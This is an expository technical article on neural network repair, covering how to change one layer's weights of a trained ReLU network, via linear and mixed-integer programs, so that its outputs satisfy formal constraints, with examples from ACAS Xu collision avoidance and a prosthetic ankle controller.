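# Repairing Trained Neural Networks to Meet Formal Output Constraints, One Layer at a Time

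## What it means to repair a trained network

Neural network repair is a family of methods for correcting a network after training. It is used when a network works well on most inputs but breaks a rule on some of them. For example, a controller might command a prosthetic ankle to move to an angle it cannot reach, or a collision-avoidance system might advise the wrong turn. Repair changes the network's weights so that its outputs obey the rule on a stated set of inputs, and it aims to preserve all other behaviour. It addresses faults that formal verification can find but not fix. A verifier is a program that either proves that a network obeys a rule on a whole region of inputs or finds an input that breaks it.

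Many repair methods change the weights of a single layer and freeze the rest. Understanding the reason for this restriction requires knowing how a network computes its output and what a repair must achieve.

### Activation patterns and linear regions

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer first applies an affine map: it multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b, the biases. It then applies an activation function to every entry of the result. Most of the repair literature works with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network with L hidden layers computes

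x₁ = ReLU(W₁x₀ + b₁), …, x_L = ReLU(W_L x_{L−1} + b_L), y = W_{L+1}x_L + b_{L+1},

where x₀ is the input and y the output. The last layer has no activation function, which makes it the easiest one to repair. The letter θ stands for all the weights and biases together. Training sets them by gradient descent, a long series of small steps, each of which lowers a numerical measure of error (the loss) on a set of examples.

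Without the ReLUs, the network's layers would combine into a single affine map. For any given input, each ReLU unit is either on (it receives a positive value and passes it through) or off (it outputs zero). The input's activation pattern records which units are on, and a set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region. Within a region, each unit acts as either the identity or the constant zero, so the network is affine there. The bends in the function come from units switching on or off between regions.

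Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy network with three hidden units and one input x, which runs from −1 to 2. Only the first unit is on between −1 and 0, only the second between 0 and 1, and both the second and third between 1 and 2. The graph of the output has three straight pieces that meet at 0 and 1. On the middle piece the output falls from 0 to −1. On the right-hand piece the third unit cancels the slope of the second, so the output stays at −1. With two inputs the pieces become flat facets over polygons. With more inputs the regions are polytopes, and in the worst case there are exponentially many of them. This switching makes repair hard because a weight's effect on the output depends on which units are on.

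### ACAS Xu, the common test case

Much of the work on repair is tested on one family of small networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft on horizontal turns. Its designers framed the choice of advisory as an optimization problem and stored the solution in a very large table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) describes how neural networks that approximate such a table cut the storage by a factor of 1000. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), networks that need less than 3 megabytes replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes.

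ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories, which are clear-of-conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system picks the advisory with the lowest score. Every network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, for a total of 300 units and roughly 13,300 weights and biases. This is much smaller than current image or language models, and results on ACAS Xu should be read with that in mind.

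Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have and checked them with their verifier, Reluplex. Property 8 concerns N₂,₉, the network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds to loss of separation. In a certain region of inputs, the network should either report clear-of-conflict or continue to advise "weak left", but Reluplex found an input on which it does neither. They had in mind retraining the network to fix this. Later researchers have used the same fault to test repair methods.

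### The repair problem

Write N(x; θ) for the output of the network on input x. A repair problem starts from the trained weights θ, a repair region X (the set of inputs on which the rule must hold) and a predicate Ψ(y, x), a formal condition on the output y that may also mention the input x. The task is to find new weights θ′ such that

Ψ(N(x; θ′), x) holds for every x in X,

while the network otherwise changes as little as possible. Property 1 of ACAS Xu fits this mould directly. Its region is a box of inputs in which the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 or more. The predicate asks that the score for clear-of-conflict be at most 1500.

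The first half of the task is exact, but the second, "as little as possible", can be read in more than one way, and the methods differ on it. Sotoudeh and Thakur minimise the change in the weights, measured as either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest one. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, object that a small change in the weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. A weight multiplies its input, so raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 changes the unit's value by 0.09 when the input is 9 and by 1 when the input is 100. The larger change may be enough to flip a decision far from the fault. Majd, Zhou and colleagues therefore minimise the original training loss, subject to the predicate. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, likewise state the goal as losing as little accuracy as possible while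 meeting the specification.

The second reading requires data. If the original training set is no longer available, SpecRepair can use uniform samples of the network instead, but these only record what the old network did, including its faults. Majd and colleagues also point out that the predicate may forbid outputs that the training data give as targets. For example, a controller trained to imitate an expert who sometimes exceeds the limit will have to imitate that expert less closely after repair. Some loss of accuracy against the old targets is then not a defect of the method, because the specification requires it.

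A predicate of this kind constrains one output at a time, which limits its use for controllers. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast for braking to help. The action that caused the crash came several steps earlier, so constraining the current output cannot prevent the crash. Their method therefore uses the system's dynamics to work out which earlier actions must change. For a standalone network, they credit repair based on output constraints with strong guarantees.

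### What a predicate can say

*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) applies the main kinds of predicate to a single device, a powered ankle prosthesis. A network reads motion sensors on the upper and lower leg and sets the ankle's angle.

The simplest rule is a fixed bound on the output. In the walking tests, the ankle angle had to stay between −14 and 24 degrees so that the mechanism would not hit its hard limits. This bound is a pair of linear inequalities that are the same for every input.

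A bound can also depend on the input. One constraint, meant to keep the ankle from jerking, limits how far the control signal α can move from one time step to the next: |α(t) − α(t−1)| ≤ 2. The network does not store its last output, so it receives its recent outputs as additional inputs. The constraint is still two linear inequalities, α(t) ≤ α(t−1) + 2 and α(t) ≥ α(t−1) − 2, but their right-hand sides vary with the input.

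If-then rules are harder. A doctor might want a patient to avoid a harmful combination of joint angles, and the experiment encoded such a rule: if the femur angle lies between −2 and −0.5 degrees, the ankle angle must be at most 1 or at least 3. The "if" is easy to handle because the femur angle is known for any particular input. The "or" is difficult because ankle angles of 0 and 4 are both allowed, but 2 is not. Linear inequalities that must all hold at once cannot describe a set with such a gap, so the predicate needs a disjunction, a choice between alternatives. A linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, cannot express that choice, but a mixed-integer program can use a whole-number variable to record which alternative applies.

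Classification requirements can also be written as linear inequalities. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest, so class i wins when yⱼ − yᵢ ≤ 0 for every other class j. With m classes, this gives m − 1 inequalities, which can be written together as Ay ≤ b. In ACAS Xu the lowest score wins, so the signs are reversed. Property 5, which requires "strong right" when a nearby intruder comes from the left, becomes four inequalities. Forbidding an answer is harder than requiring one. Property 3 requires that clear-of-conflict *not* win when an intruder is directly ahead and closing, so at least one of the other four scores must be lower, which is again a disjunction.

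Property 8, which N₂,₉ violates, allows either of two advisories, so it also contains an "or". Two groups of researchers removed the "or" by imposing a stronger condition. Majd and colleagues (2021) required both permitted advisories to score below the other three. Sotoudeh and Thakur required, at each point they had to check, whichever of the two the faulty network already preferred there. Any network that meets either of these conditions also meets property 8, but a network can meet property 8 without meeting them. A method that uses a stronger condition can therefore report that no repair exists when property 8 itself would have allowed one.

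### Points and regions

The set X may be a finite list of inputs or a continuous region. Point repair guarantees that the predicate holds for each input in the list, while region repair guarantees it for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region, which is usually a polytope or a union of polytopes.

The toy network above shows the gap. Suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The network meets this constraint at x = 0.5, where it returns −0.5, but violates it at x = 1, where it returns −1. Testing only the first point would have revealed nothing to repair, and a point repair at two or three inputs guarantees nothing about the inputs between them. The prosthesis method is a point repair. Majd and colleagues ran it on 150 samples and warn that its guarantee covers only those samples, so the user must choose samples that represent the situations the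 device will encounter.

Regions often come from the problem itself. A common one in verification is the box of all inputs within a small distance ε of a given input, where the classification must not change. Sotoudeh and Thakur took a network that classifies handwritten digits and performed poorly on foggy images. They required the right answer on every image along the straight line from a clean image to its foggy version, so that the repair covered every intermediate amount of fog. As this example shows, a region can be as thin as a line. An image of 784 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, so a guarantee on a hundred lines covers infinitely many images but leaves almost all of the space uncovered.

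### Measuring a repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur define four terms that recur in their experiments. Efficacy is the share of the repair set that the repaired network gets right. Generalization is the accuracy gained on similar faulty inputs that the repair did not use. Drawdown is the accuracy lost on inputs that the repair was not meant to affect. Locality is the broader aim behind drawdown, that the repaired network should behave as the original did on inputs unlike the faulty ones. In the fog experiment, the generalization set was 10,000 foggy test images, of which the original network classified 19.5% correctly. The drawdown set was the same images without fog, of which it classified 96.5% correctly.

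A repair can generalize only if the faulty inputs have something in common. When the same researchers repaired an image classifier on photographs that such networks tend to misread, they could not build a generalization set because the photographs shared no feature that a repair might have picked up.

Other papers use these terms differently. Majd and colleagues define repair efficacy as the share of violations removed on test inputs, most of them unseen, which makes it closer to generalization. On the repair samples themselves, their method guarantees 100%. They also report "introduced bugs", the share of originally safe test inputs that the repair made unsafe. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "backward compatibility" for nearly the same measure, the probability that the repaired model misclassifies an input that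 the old model classified correctly. Both measures count only new errors, whereas drawdown also subtracts the errors that the repair corrects. A repair that breaks a hundred inputs in the drawdown set and corrects a hundred others has a drawdown of zero, although a user who relied on the first hundred would notice. The measures agree with drawdown only when the old network was right on the whole drawdown set, as it was in Sotoudeh and Thakur's ACAS Xu experiment.

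### Why not simply retrain?

The two obvious ways to fix a faulty network, retraining and fine-tuning, often help but do not solve the problem stated above. Retraining starts over on the original data with the faulty inputs added. Fine-tuning continues gradient descent from the existing weights on a small set built around the faulty inputs.

Retraining needs the original data, which may be private medical records, may fall under rules that require deletion, or may be lost. It also repeats all the computation of training. Standard gradient descent on examples needs a label giving the target value for each one, but a predicate supplies only a range. For example, an ankle angle that must not exceed 24 degrees could be 24, 20, or 3. Somebody has to choose the value, and Majd and colleagues labelled the violating samples by hand for their comparison. SpecRepair avoids this by adding a penalty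 for broken inequalities to the loss, but a verifier still has to establish whether the resulting network obeys the rule.

Forgetting is the best-documented problem with fine-tuning. Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, until it classified all 752 of their difficult photographs correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 13.4 or 15.4 percentage points, depending on the batch size. On the digit network, fine-tuning with ten fog lines lowered accuracy by 8.3 points at one learning rate and 56 at another, and one run with fifty lines left accuracy close to chance. Fine-tuning N₂,₉ introduced errors on 650 of 5,466 inputs that the network had handled correctly. Errors on the sampled repair set also rose, from 3 to 181, before Sotoudeh and Thakur stopped the run after 78 minutes. They also tried a cautious variant that tuned a single layer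 and stopped early. This barely affected SqueezeNet's accuracy on ordinary images, but it raised accuracy on the difficult photographs only from about 18% to at most 28%. Majd and colleagues describe a related problem in which adding samples from one region of the input space lowers accuracy in another, so the developer has to keep fixing faults in new places.

The evidence is mixed. In the prosthesis experiments, retraining from scratch removed 98% of violations of the rate limit, the same share as the formal repair, and introduced only slightly more new faults (0.28% of safe inputs against 0.19%). On the if-then rule, retraining removed 76% of violations and the formal repair removed 93%. In a comparison of 16 methods under one set-up by You and colleagues, methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole model corrected more errors on average than those that target layers or neurons. No method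 was best at fixing errors while also preserving fairness, robustness and backward compatibility. These results matter when the aim is better accuracy on future data. They are less relevant to repair in the sense used here, because the study counted wrong predictions as faults and did not require any method to satisfy a predicate throughout a region. It also included only two layer-level methods, neither of which was Sotoudeh and Thakur's.

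However well retraining performs on average, it cannot prove that a repair is impossible. If gradient descent stops with violations remaining, the developer does not know whether the network is beyond repair or whether another learning rate would have worked, and can only try again. A method that poses repair as a set of constraints can prove that its search space contains no solution. When Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to correct all 752 photographs by changing one layer of SqueezeNet at a time, their solver found a repair in seven of the ten layers, timed out on one, and proved that the other two had no repair of the kind it was looking for.

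## Why freezing all but one layer makes repair easier

To prove that a layer has no repair, a solver must rule out every setting of that layer's weights. Whether it can depends on the form of the constraints, which changes with the number of layers left free. A network with two hidden units is enough to show the difference.

### A network with two hidden units

Take a single input x and let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(1 − x), y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + b,

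with v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0 and b = 0. Suppose the output must be at least 0.3 for every x from 0 to 0.2. The network returns x itself there, so it breaks the rule on the whole region.

Let only the last layer change, so that v₁, v₂ and b are the unknowns. Between 0 and 0.2 both hidden units are on, whatever values the unknowns take, and the output is v₁x + v₂(1 − x) + b. This is affine in x, so its lowest value on the region lies at one of the two ends. The rule holds throughout if it holds there:

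at x = 0: v₂ + b ≥ 0.3

at x = 0.2: 0.2v₁ + 0.8v₂ + b ≥ 0.3

Both inequalities are linear in the unknowns, because 0.2 and 0.8 are constants computed by the frozen hidden layer. Minimising the largest weight change subject to them is a linear program (LP). Minimising the squared error on the training data instead gives a convex quadratic program, as Majd and colleagues note for last-layer repair in general. Setting either b or v₂ to 0.3 solves the problem, but the two repairs behave differently outside the region. The valid repairs form a convex set, so the point halfway between any two of them is also valid. A solver therefore cannot get stuck at a repair that is only locally best, and if no valid repair exists, it can prove that.

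Now free the hidden layer as well. Write its units as ReLU(a₁x + c₁) and ReLU(a₂x + c₂), where training set a₁ = 1, c₁ = 0, a₂ = −1 and c₂ = 1. While both units are on, the condition at x = 0.2 becomes

0.2v₁a₁ + v₁c₁ + 0.2v₂a₂ + v₂c₂ + b ≥ 0.3.

Four of the five terms now multiply one unknown by another, and the valid repairs no longer form a convex set. Raising c₁ to 0.3 gives the output x + 0.3, and setting v₁ = −1 and b = 0.5 instead gives 0.5 − x. Both outputs satisfy the rule. Halfway between these two repairs, v₁ is 0, c₁ is 0.15 and b is 0.25, so the output is 0.25 on the whole region, which violates the rule.

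The units can also switch on or off within the region. With a₁ = 10, c₁ = −1, a₂ = −10, c₂ = 1, v₁ = v₂ = 1 and b = 0, the second unit turns off at x = 0.1, where the first turns on. The output is 1 at both ends of the region but 0 in the middle, so checking the two ends is no longer enough.

If only the hidden layer can change, the conditions no longer multiply unknown weights together, but each ReLU can still switch on or off. With v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0 and b = 0 held fixed, the condition at x = 0.2 is ReLU(0.2a₁ + c₁) ≥ 0.3. This fails if the unit is off, because the output is then 0, and becomes the linear inequality 0.2a₁ + c₁ ≥ 0.3 if the unit is on. Each case is easy to solve, so the difficulty comes from the number of cases.

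### The same argument in a deep network

Suppose layer ℓ is the repair layer, the only one whose weights and biases may change. For a given input x₀, the frozen earlier layers produce a fixed vector x_{ℓ−1}, so W_ℓx_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ is linear in the unknown weights and biases. The later layers multiply this result by constant weights and apply their ReLUs, so no unknown multiplies another. The remaining nonlinearity is whether each ReLU from layer ℓ onwards is on or off, which a mixed-integer program can represent with a binary variable.

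Fewer ReLUs can switch on or off as the repair layer moves towards the output. In an ACAS Xu network, repairing the first hidden layer at one input leaves 300 units that may switch, repairing the last hidden layer leaves 50, and repairing the output layer leaves none. Each input has its own activation pattern, so repairing the last hidden layer at a hundred inputs raises the count from 50 to 5,000. If all seven layers are free, the output is a polynomial in the weights even when the activation pattern is known, and a single term can be a product of seven unknown weights, one from each layer. Majd and colleagues cite these products and the ReLUs as their reason for not repairing all the layers at once, and they describe single-layer repair as a sub-optimal solution to the full problem.

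### Using a verifier to find the smallest change

When only one layer can change, repairing a network at a list of points has the same form as verification. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) bases a repair method on this. A verifier normally keeps the weights fixed and searches for an input. The method instead keeps the faulty input fixed and constructs a second network whose inputs are the weight changes.

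Their example has two inputs, two hidden units, two output scores and no biases. On the input (3, 4) the hidden units return 0 and 2 and the scores are −2 and 2, so the second class wins, and the aim is to make the first class win or tie. Let w₁ to w₄ be the changes to the hidden layer's weights. The hidden units become

ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) and ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2).

The first score is the first unit minus the second, and the second score is the reverse. A verifier can search for values of w₁ to w₄ between −δ and δ that make the first score at least as high as the second. Repeating this query in a binary search over δ finds the smallest sufficient change, up to a small tolerance. If the verifier is sound and complete, so is the repair method within the chosen layer.

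When only the output layer can change instead, the hidden values 0 and 2 are constants, so the query becomes a linear program. Its optimal solution changes two weights by 1 each. The hidden layer has a smaller repair, but it is harder to compute. Changing w₂ and w₄ to −2/7 (about −0.29) turns the second unit off and leaves both scores at zero.

To repair several points at once, the method copies the constructed network once for each point, and all the copies share the same weight changes. Because the computation needed for verification can grow exponentially with network size, Goldberger and colleagues restricted their experiments to the output layer. They first tried to remove watermarks from a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 150 units. A watermark here is a secret input that the owner has trained the network to give an odd label, so that they can recognise a stolen copy. The researchers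 looked for the smallest change to the 1,500 output weights that would change the label of chosen watermarks.

When they measured that change by its largest entry, they could remove all 100 watermarks with an LP solver, but accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 97% to an average of 87% for one watermark, 59% for five and about 5% for all 100, which is worse than guessing. Repairs did less harm when they instead measured the change by the sum of its absolute values. Average accuracy was then 94% after one removal and 86% after five, although the worst single removal left only 56%. With this measure they stopped at five watermarks because the computation became too slow, partly because of how they encoded the problem. They believed that the absolute values ruled out an LP, but Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that an LP works if each change w is given an auxiliary variable t with t ≥ w and t ≥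 −w, and the solver minimises the sum of the t's.

The second experiment tried to repair a network's behavior over a whole region of inputs. The researchers started with an ACAS Xu network that violated a property and repeated three steps: a verifier looks for an input that breaks the property, the program adds that input to a list, and the repair step finds the smallest output-layer change that corrects every input on the list. The first two rounds changed one weight each and the third changed two, by only a few thousandths. The researchers stopped the program after several days, while it was verifying the third modification. They suggest that the fault may have been hard to remove because the counterexamples lay far apart.

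Later papers describe the method as more limited than this. Sotoudeh and Thakur say it repaired three points after a few days, and Majd and colleagues write that it can guarantee the repair of only one. But the watermark experiment shows the last-layer step could handle a hundred points. On ACAS Xu, the program was stuck checking the region when it was stopped.

### From a list of points to a region

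Adding counterexamples one at a time turns region repair into a series of point repairs, but the series is not guaranteed to end. Region repair is difficult because the repair layer's input is no longer constant. As x₀ moves through the region, x_{ℓ−1} moves too, so W_ℓx_{ℓ−1} multiplies unknown weights by varying inputs. The problem also has a different logical form, since there must exist weights such that the predicate holds *for all* inputs in the region.

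Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, explain why repair is harder than verification. A verifier can settle a statement about all inputs with a single search for an input that breaks it. Repair puts "there exist weights" in front of "for all inputs", so one such search is no longer enough, because each candidate setting of the weights needs its own check over every input in the region.

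The output layer is a partial exception. Changing its weights doesn't move the linear regions, so checking a finite list of corner points is enough to cover the whole repair region, as checking the two ends was in the example above. The list can be exponentially long, but the constraints at those points are linear. If a hidden layer is repaired instead, the corners move as its weights change.

Cohen and Stricman gave the full "exist, for all" formula to Z3, a general-purpose logic solver. Because the formula multiplies variables, Z3 has to use a procedure whose running time grows double-exponentially with their number. They therefore froze all but a few individual weights, rather than whole layers. In a first trial, they freed one weight and one bias in a network with eight neurons. Z3 found values that guaranteed the right class for every input within a distance of 8 from the point (−10,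 −10), measured as the sum of the differences in the two coordinates. The networks in their main experiments had 22 and 162 weights and biases, far fewer than an ACAS Xu network. The method guarantees the output across a whole region without changing the architecture, but only at this very small scale.

### How hard the problem is in theory

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. No polynomial-time method is known for any NP-hard problem. Sotoudeh and Thakur state that repairing even a single layer of an ordinary network is NP-hard, citing Goldberger and colleagues. However, the construction in the cited paper reduces repair to verification. This shows that point repair is no harder than verification, but does not show that point repair is hard.

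Repairing one hidden layer is NP-hard even at a single point. This can be shown with a ReLU network that Wurm (2026) uses for other purposes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. The network takes n numbers, reads 1 as true and 0 as false, and counts how many of the m clauses of a logical formula they satisfy. Other real numbers never produce a higher count than the true-or-false values they round to. If we put a layer with free weights in front of this network and give that layer the constant input 1, choosing its weights amounts to choosing the truth values. If the predicate requires an output of at least m at this input, a repair exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

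Repair problems over whole regions fall in larger complexity classes. In Wurm's version, the predicate must hold on a whole region, and at most k weights may change, anywhere in the network. If the new weights must come from a finite grid of rational values, the problem lies in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because once the k new weights are guessed, only ordinary verification remains. In NP, the first level, the question is whether something exists; at the second level, it is whether something exists that passes every test in a given family. If the weights may be any real numbers, the problem lies in ∃∀ℝ, the class of questions with the same "exist, for all" pattern over real numbers and polynomial inequalities.

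Both results are upper bounds. Wurm only conjectures that the problems are complete for their classes, meaning as hard as any problem in them. Cohen and Stricman had earlier stated, without proof, that repair is complete for the second level. According to Wurm, a tool that searches over continuous weights and then rounds them to a grid has switched from the real-number problem to the grid problem, and its makers should say which one it solves.

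Another of Wurm's theorems isolates the effect of the products by considering networks with no ReLUs, in which every unit outputs its weighted sum. With fixed weights, the usual verification questions about such networks can be answered in polynomial time. But if the weights can vary within small intervals, as they might in faulty hardware, deciding whether some combination of weights and input produces a forbidden output is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Narrowing the intervals does not make the problem easier.

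Many complete verifiers use mixed-integer linear encodings, in which the weights are constants. The theorem implies that no such encoding of polynomial size can handle free weights in general, unless two complexity classes that most researchers think are different are equal. The proof requires some weights to appear in two places, as they do in convolutional layers, and the question is open for networks in which every weight appears once. The theorem is about faults rather than repair, but it supports the case for freezing layers, because multiplying unknown weights by unknown values is enough to make a problem hard even when no neuron switches on or off.

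### What freezing gives up

Freezing layers shrinks the search space, so the smallest single-layer repair may be larger than necessary. Refaeli and Katz (2021) give a small example in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*. On the input 1, their network gives the two classes scores of 11 and −11, but the second score should be higher by at least 0.1. The smallest single-layer repair, measured by the sum of the absolute changes, lowers one output weight from 1 to −1.21, a change of 2.21. A two-layer repair needs a total change of 2.11. It sets an early weight of 0.01 to zero, which removes a signal that the next layer magnifies to 10, and raises one output weight from −1 to 1.1.

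The tool 3M-DNN repairs more than one layer by splitting the network in two at a chosen layer and trying new values for that layer's output at each faulty input. The first part of the network must then produce those values, and the second part must turn them into a correct output. Each is a single-layer problem, because fixing the values in between means that unknown weights from different layers are no longer multiplied together. There are infinitely many values to try, so the tool searches heuristically until it reaches a time limit. Any repair it returns is correct at the given inputs but may not be the smallest, and a repair may exist even if the search fails to find one.

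In practice, repairing two layers instead of one made the weight changes only slightly smaller. Refaeli and Katz repaired a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 units, in 2,000 trials with one faulty input and 2,000 with two. With one faulty input, the largest weight change averaged 0.0305 for two-layer repair and 0.0307 for single-layer repair. With two, the averages were 0.0459 and 0.0464. Accuracy after repair differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. The single-layer method usually finished within a minute, while the two-layer search took longer, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. They tried changing three layers once, for up to an hour, and found only a much larger change of 0.25. The single-layer method could change only the output layer, so the experiment did not compare two-layer repair with repairing the best hidden layer.

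Freezing can also rule out a repair. For example, the trained two-unit network might be required to output at least 0.3 at x = 0.2 and x = 0.6 but at most 0 at x = 0.4. Changing only the last layer cannot achieve this, because the frozen hidden units make the output a straight line between 0 and 1. Changing only the hidden layer also fails, because with v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0 and b = 0 the output is ReLU(a₁x + c₁), which can rise or fall as x grows but cannot do both. Changing both layers works. Setting a₁ = 1, c₁ = −0.4, a₂ = −1, c₂ = 0.4 and v₁ = v₂ = 2 gives outputs of 0.4, 0 and 0.4 at the three points. A solver that tried one layer at a time would therefore find no repair, even though one exists.

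## Repairing one layer by mixed-integer optimization

With all but one layer frozen, repair at a given input is hard only because the ReLUs from the repair layer onwards may switch on or off. Majd and colleagues use a general-purpose solver to determine which ones are on. Their 2021 method formulates the repair as a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP), which minimises a quadratic objective under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. They later developed the method into a Python tool, NNRepLayer, and used it on the prosthetic ankle.

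### Sampling the inputs

A repair region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the method works with a finite sample. Majd and colleagues draw equal numbers of inputs from the repair region and from the whole training domain, and pair each input with its original target output. The predicate applies only to the samples in the repair region. The loss includes all the samples, which penalizes repairs that make the network less accurate on other inputs.

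Next, the program runs each sample's input through the frozen layers before the repair layer, as in an ordinary forward pass, and stores the result. These values are constants from then on, so the size of the earlier layers does not affect the solver. If the repair layer is the first hidden layer, the constants are the inputs.

According to the code repository *NNRepLayer*, by DaitTan, the user supplies a network trained in TensorFlow or PyTorch, a set of faulty and correct samples, and the layer to repair. The tool then passes the mixed-integer program to a solver such as Gurobi or CPLEX.

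### The program

Let ℓ be the repair layer in a network with L hidden layers. Write x_{i,n} for the output of layer i on sample n, y_n for the network's output and t_n for the target. The solver looks for new values of W_ℓ and b_ℓ, along with some auxiliary variables for each sample, that

minimise Σₙ ‖y_n − t_n‖² + δ

subject to the following constraints for every sample n:

x_{i,n} − s_{i,n} = W_i x_{i−1,n} + b_i, for each hidden layer i from ℓ to L

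0 ≤ x_{i,n} ≤ Bφ_{i,n}, 0 ≤ s_{i,n} ≤ A(1 − φ_{i,n}), φ_{i,n} ∈ {0, 1}

y_n = W_{L+1}x_{L,n} + b_{L+1}

Ψ(y_n, x_{0,n}), if x_{0,n} lies in the repair region

|w − w_old| ≤ δ, for every weight and bias w in layer ℓ.

The first constraint sets each unit's weighted sum equal to x − s, where x is meant to be the positive part, which is the ReLU's output, and s the size of the negative part. A sum of 3 should give x = 3 and s = 0, and a sum of −2 should give x = 0 and s = 2. But this constraint alone would also allow x = 5 and s = 2 for a sum of 3.

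The second constraint rules this out with a binary variable φ for each unit. If φ is 1, the unit is on and s must be zero. If φ is 0, the unit is off and x must be zero. The constants A and B are large enough that the weighted sum always lies between −A and B. For a unit whose sum lies between −3 and 5, the constraints are x ≤ 5φ and s ≤ 3(1 − φ). This is called the "big-M" encoding, after the large constants. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) uses an equivalent form to embed trained networks with fixed weights in larger optimization problems.

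Freezing every layer except the one being repaired keeps the forward pass linear. By contrast, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) encodes the training process and treats the weights of every layer as variables, so its forward pass needs quadratic constraints.

The third constraint computes the network's output from the last hidden layer. If the output layer is the repair layer, the first two constraints disappear and W_{L+1} and b_{L+1} become the unknowns. No binary variables remain, so with a linear predicate the problem is the convex quadratic program mentioned earlier.

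The predicate is a hard constraint, so the solver cannot violate it slightly to lower the loss, as gradient descent with a penalty term can. The last constraint makes δ the largest change to any weight or bias.

The objective adds the training loss to δ without a weighting factor, so the balance between them depends on the number of samples. For example, the two-unit network from the previous section returns x, and the rule requires at least 0.3 at x = 0 and x = 0.2. Suppose the hidden layer is the repair layer and the original outputs, 0 and 0.2, are the targets. With one copy of each sample, the program changes the first unit from ReLU(x) to ReLU(0.7x + 0.3), which keeps δ at 0.3. With a hundred copies of each, the loss outweighs δ, and the program makes the output a constant 0.3, which is closer to the targets but requires a weight change of 1. Both repairs satisfy the rule at both inputs,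 but at x = 2 the first returns 1.7 and the second returns 0.3.

### Why the bounds matter

The program excludes valid repairs if A or B is too small, and the solver slows down if they are too large.

Solvers for such programs use branch and bound. The solver first lets every φ take any value from 0 to 1, which gives an easier convex problem whose optimum is at least as good as the true one. It then picks a φ with a fractional value, solves two new problems, one with φ = 0 and one with φ = 1, and continues in this way. It can discard a branch when the relaxed optimum there is worse than a solution it has already found.

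This works well only if the relaxed problem resembles the real one. For example, a unit whose weighted sum is 0 has a true output of 0. With A = 3 and B = 5, the relaxed unit can output 1.875 when φ is 3/8. With A = 300 and B = 500, it can output 187.5. With the larger values, the solver poorly estimates how good a solution each branch could contain, so it discards few branches.

NNRepLayer obtains the bounds by interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take. Suppose the frozen layers pass the values 2 and 1 to a unit with weights 1 and −1 and no bias, so its weighted sum is 1. If each weight and the bias may change by up to 0.5, the sum can move by 0.5 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 2 in either direction, so it lies between −1 and 3. If they may change by only 0.2, the sum lies between 0.2 and 1.8, so the unit is always on and does not need a binary variable.

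The calculation needs a finite range for the free weights, so the user must cap δ before the solver starts. A tight cap makes the search easier, but an infeasible result rules out only repairs within the cap.

The calculation continues from the repair layer to the output one layer at a time. To find a unit's lowest possible sum, it combines the lowest inputs on positive weights with the highest inputs on negative weights. This treats the inputs as independent, although they usually aren't. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), where x₁ runs from 0 to 8 and x₂ from −1 to 1. Either unit can reach 14, but not both at once, because the first does so only at x₂ = 1 and the second only at x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic combines the two maxima anyway and gives a lower bound of −1.8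 for the output, which never falls below −0.6. Such errors can build up from layer to layer, so repairing an early layer tends to give the solver looser bounds as well as more binary variables.

### Predicates with an "or"

The 2021 method accepts only linear predicates. The later version, which Majd and colleagues used to repair the prosthesis, also accepts mixed-integer linear predicates, so it can handle disjunctions.

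Take the rule that the ankle angle must be at most 1 degree or at least 3 when the femur angle lies between −2 and −0.5. The program includes this constraint only for samples in that range. Suppose the ankle angle α also has to stay between −14 and 24 degrees. One more binary variable q for each affected sample expresses the choice:

α ≤ 1 + 23q

α ≥ 3 − 17(1 − q)

With q = 0, the first inequality requires an angle of at most 1, and the second requires only that it be at least −14, which the fixed bound already ensures. With q = 1, the second inequality requires an angle of at least 3, and the first has no effect. The solver chooses the value of q that gives the better objective value.

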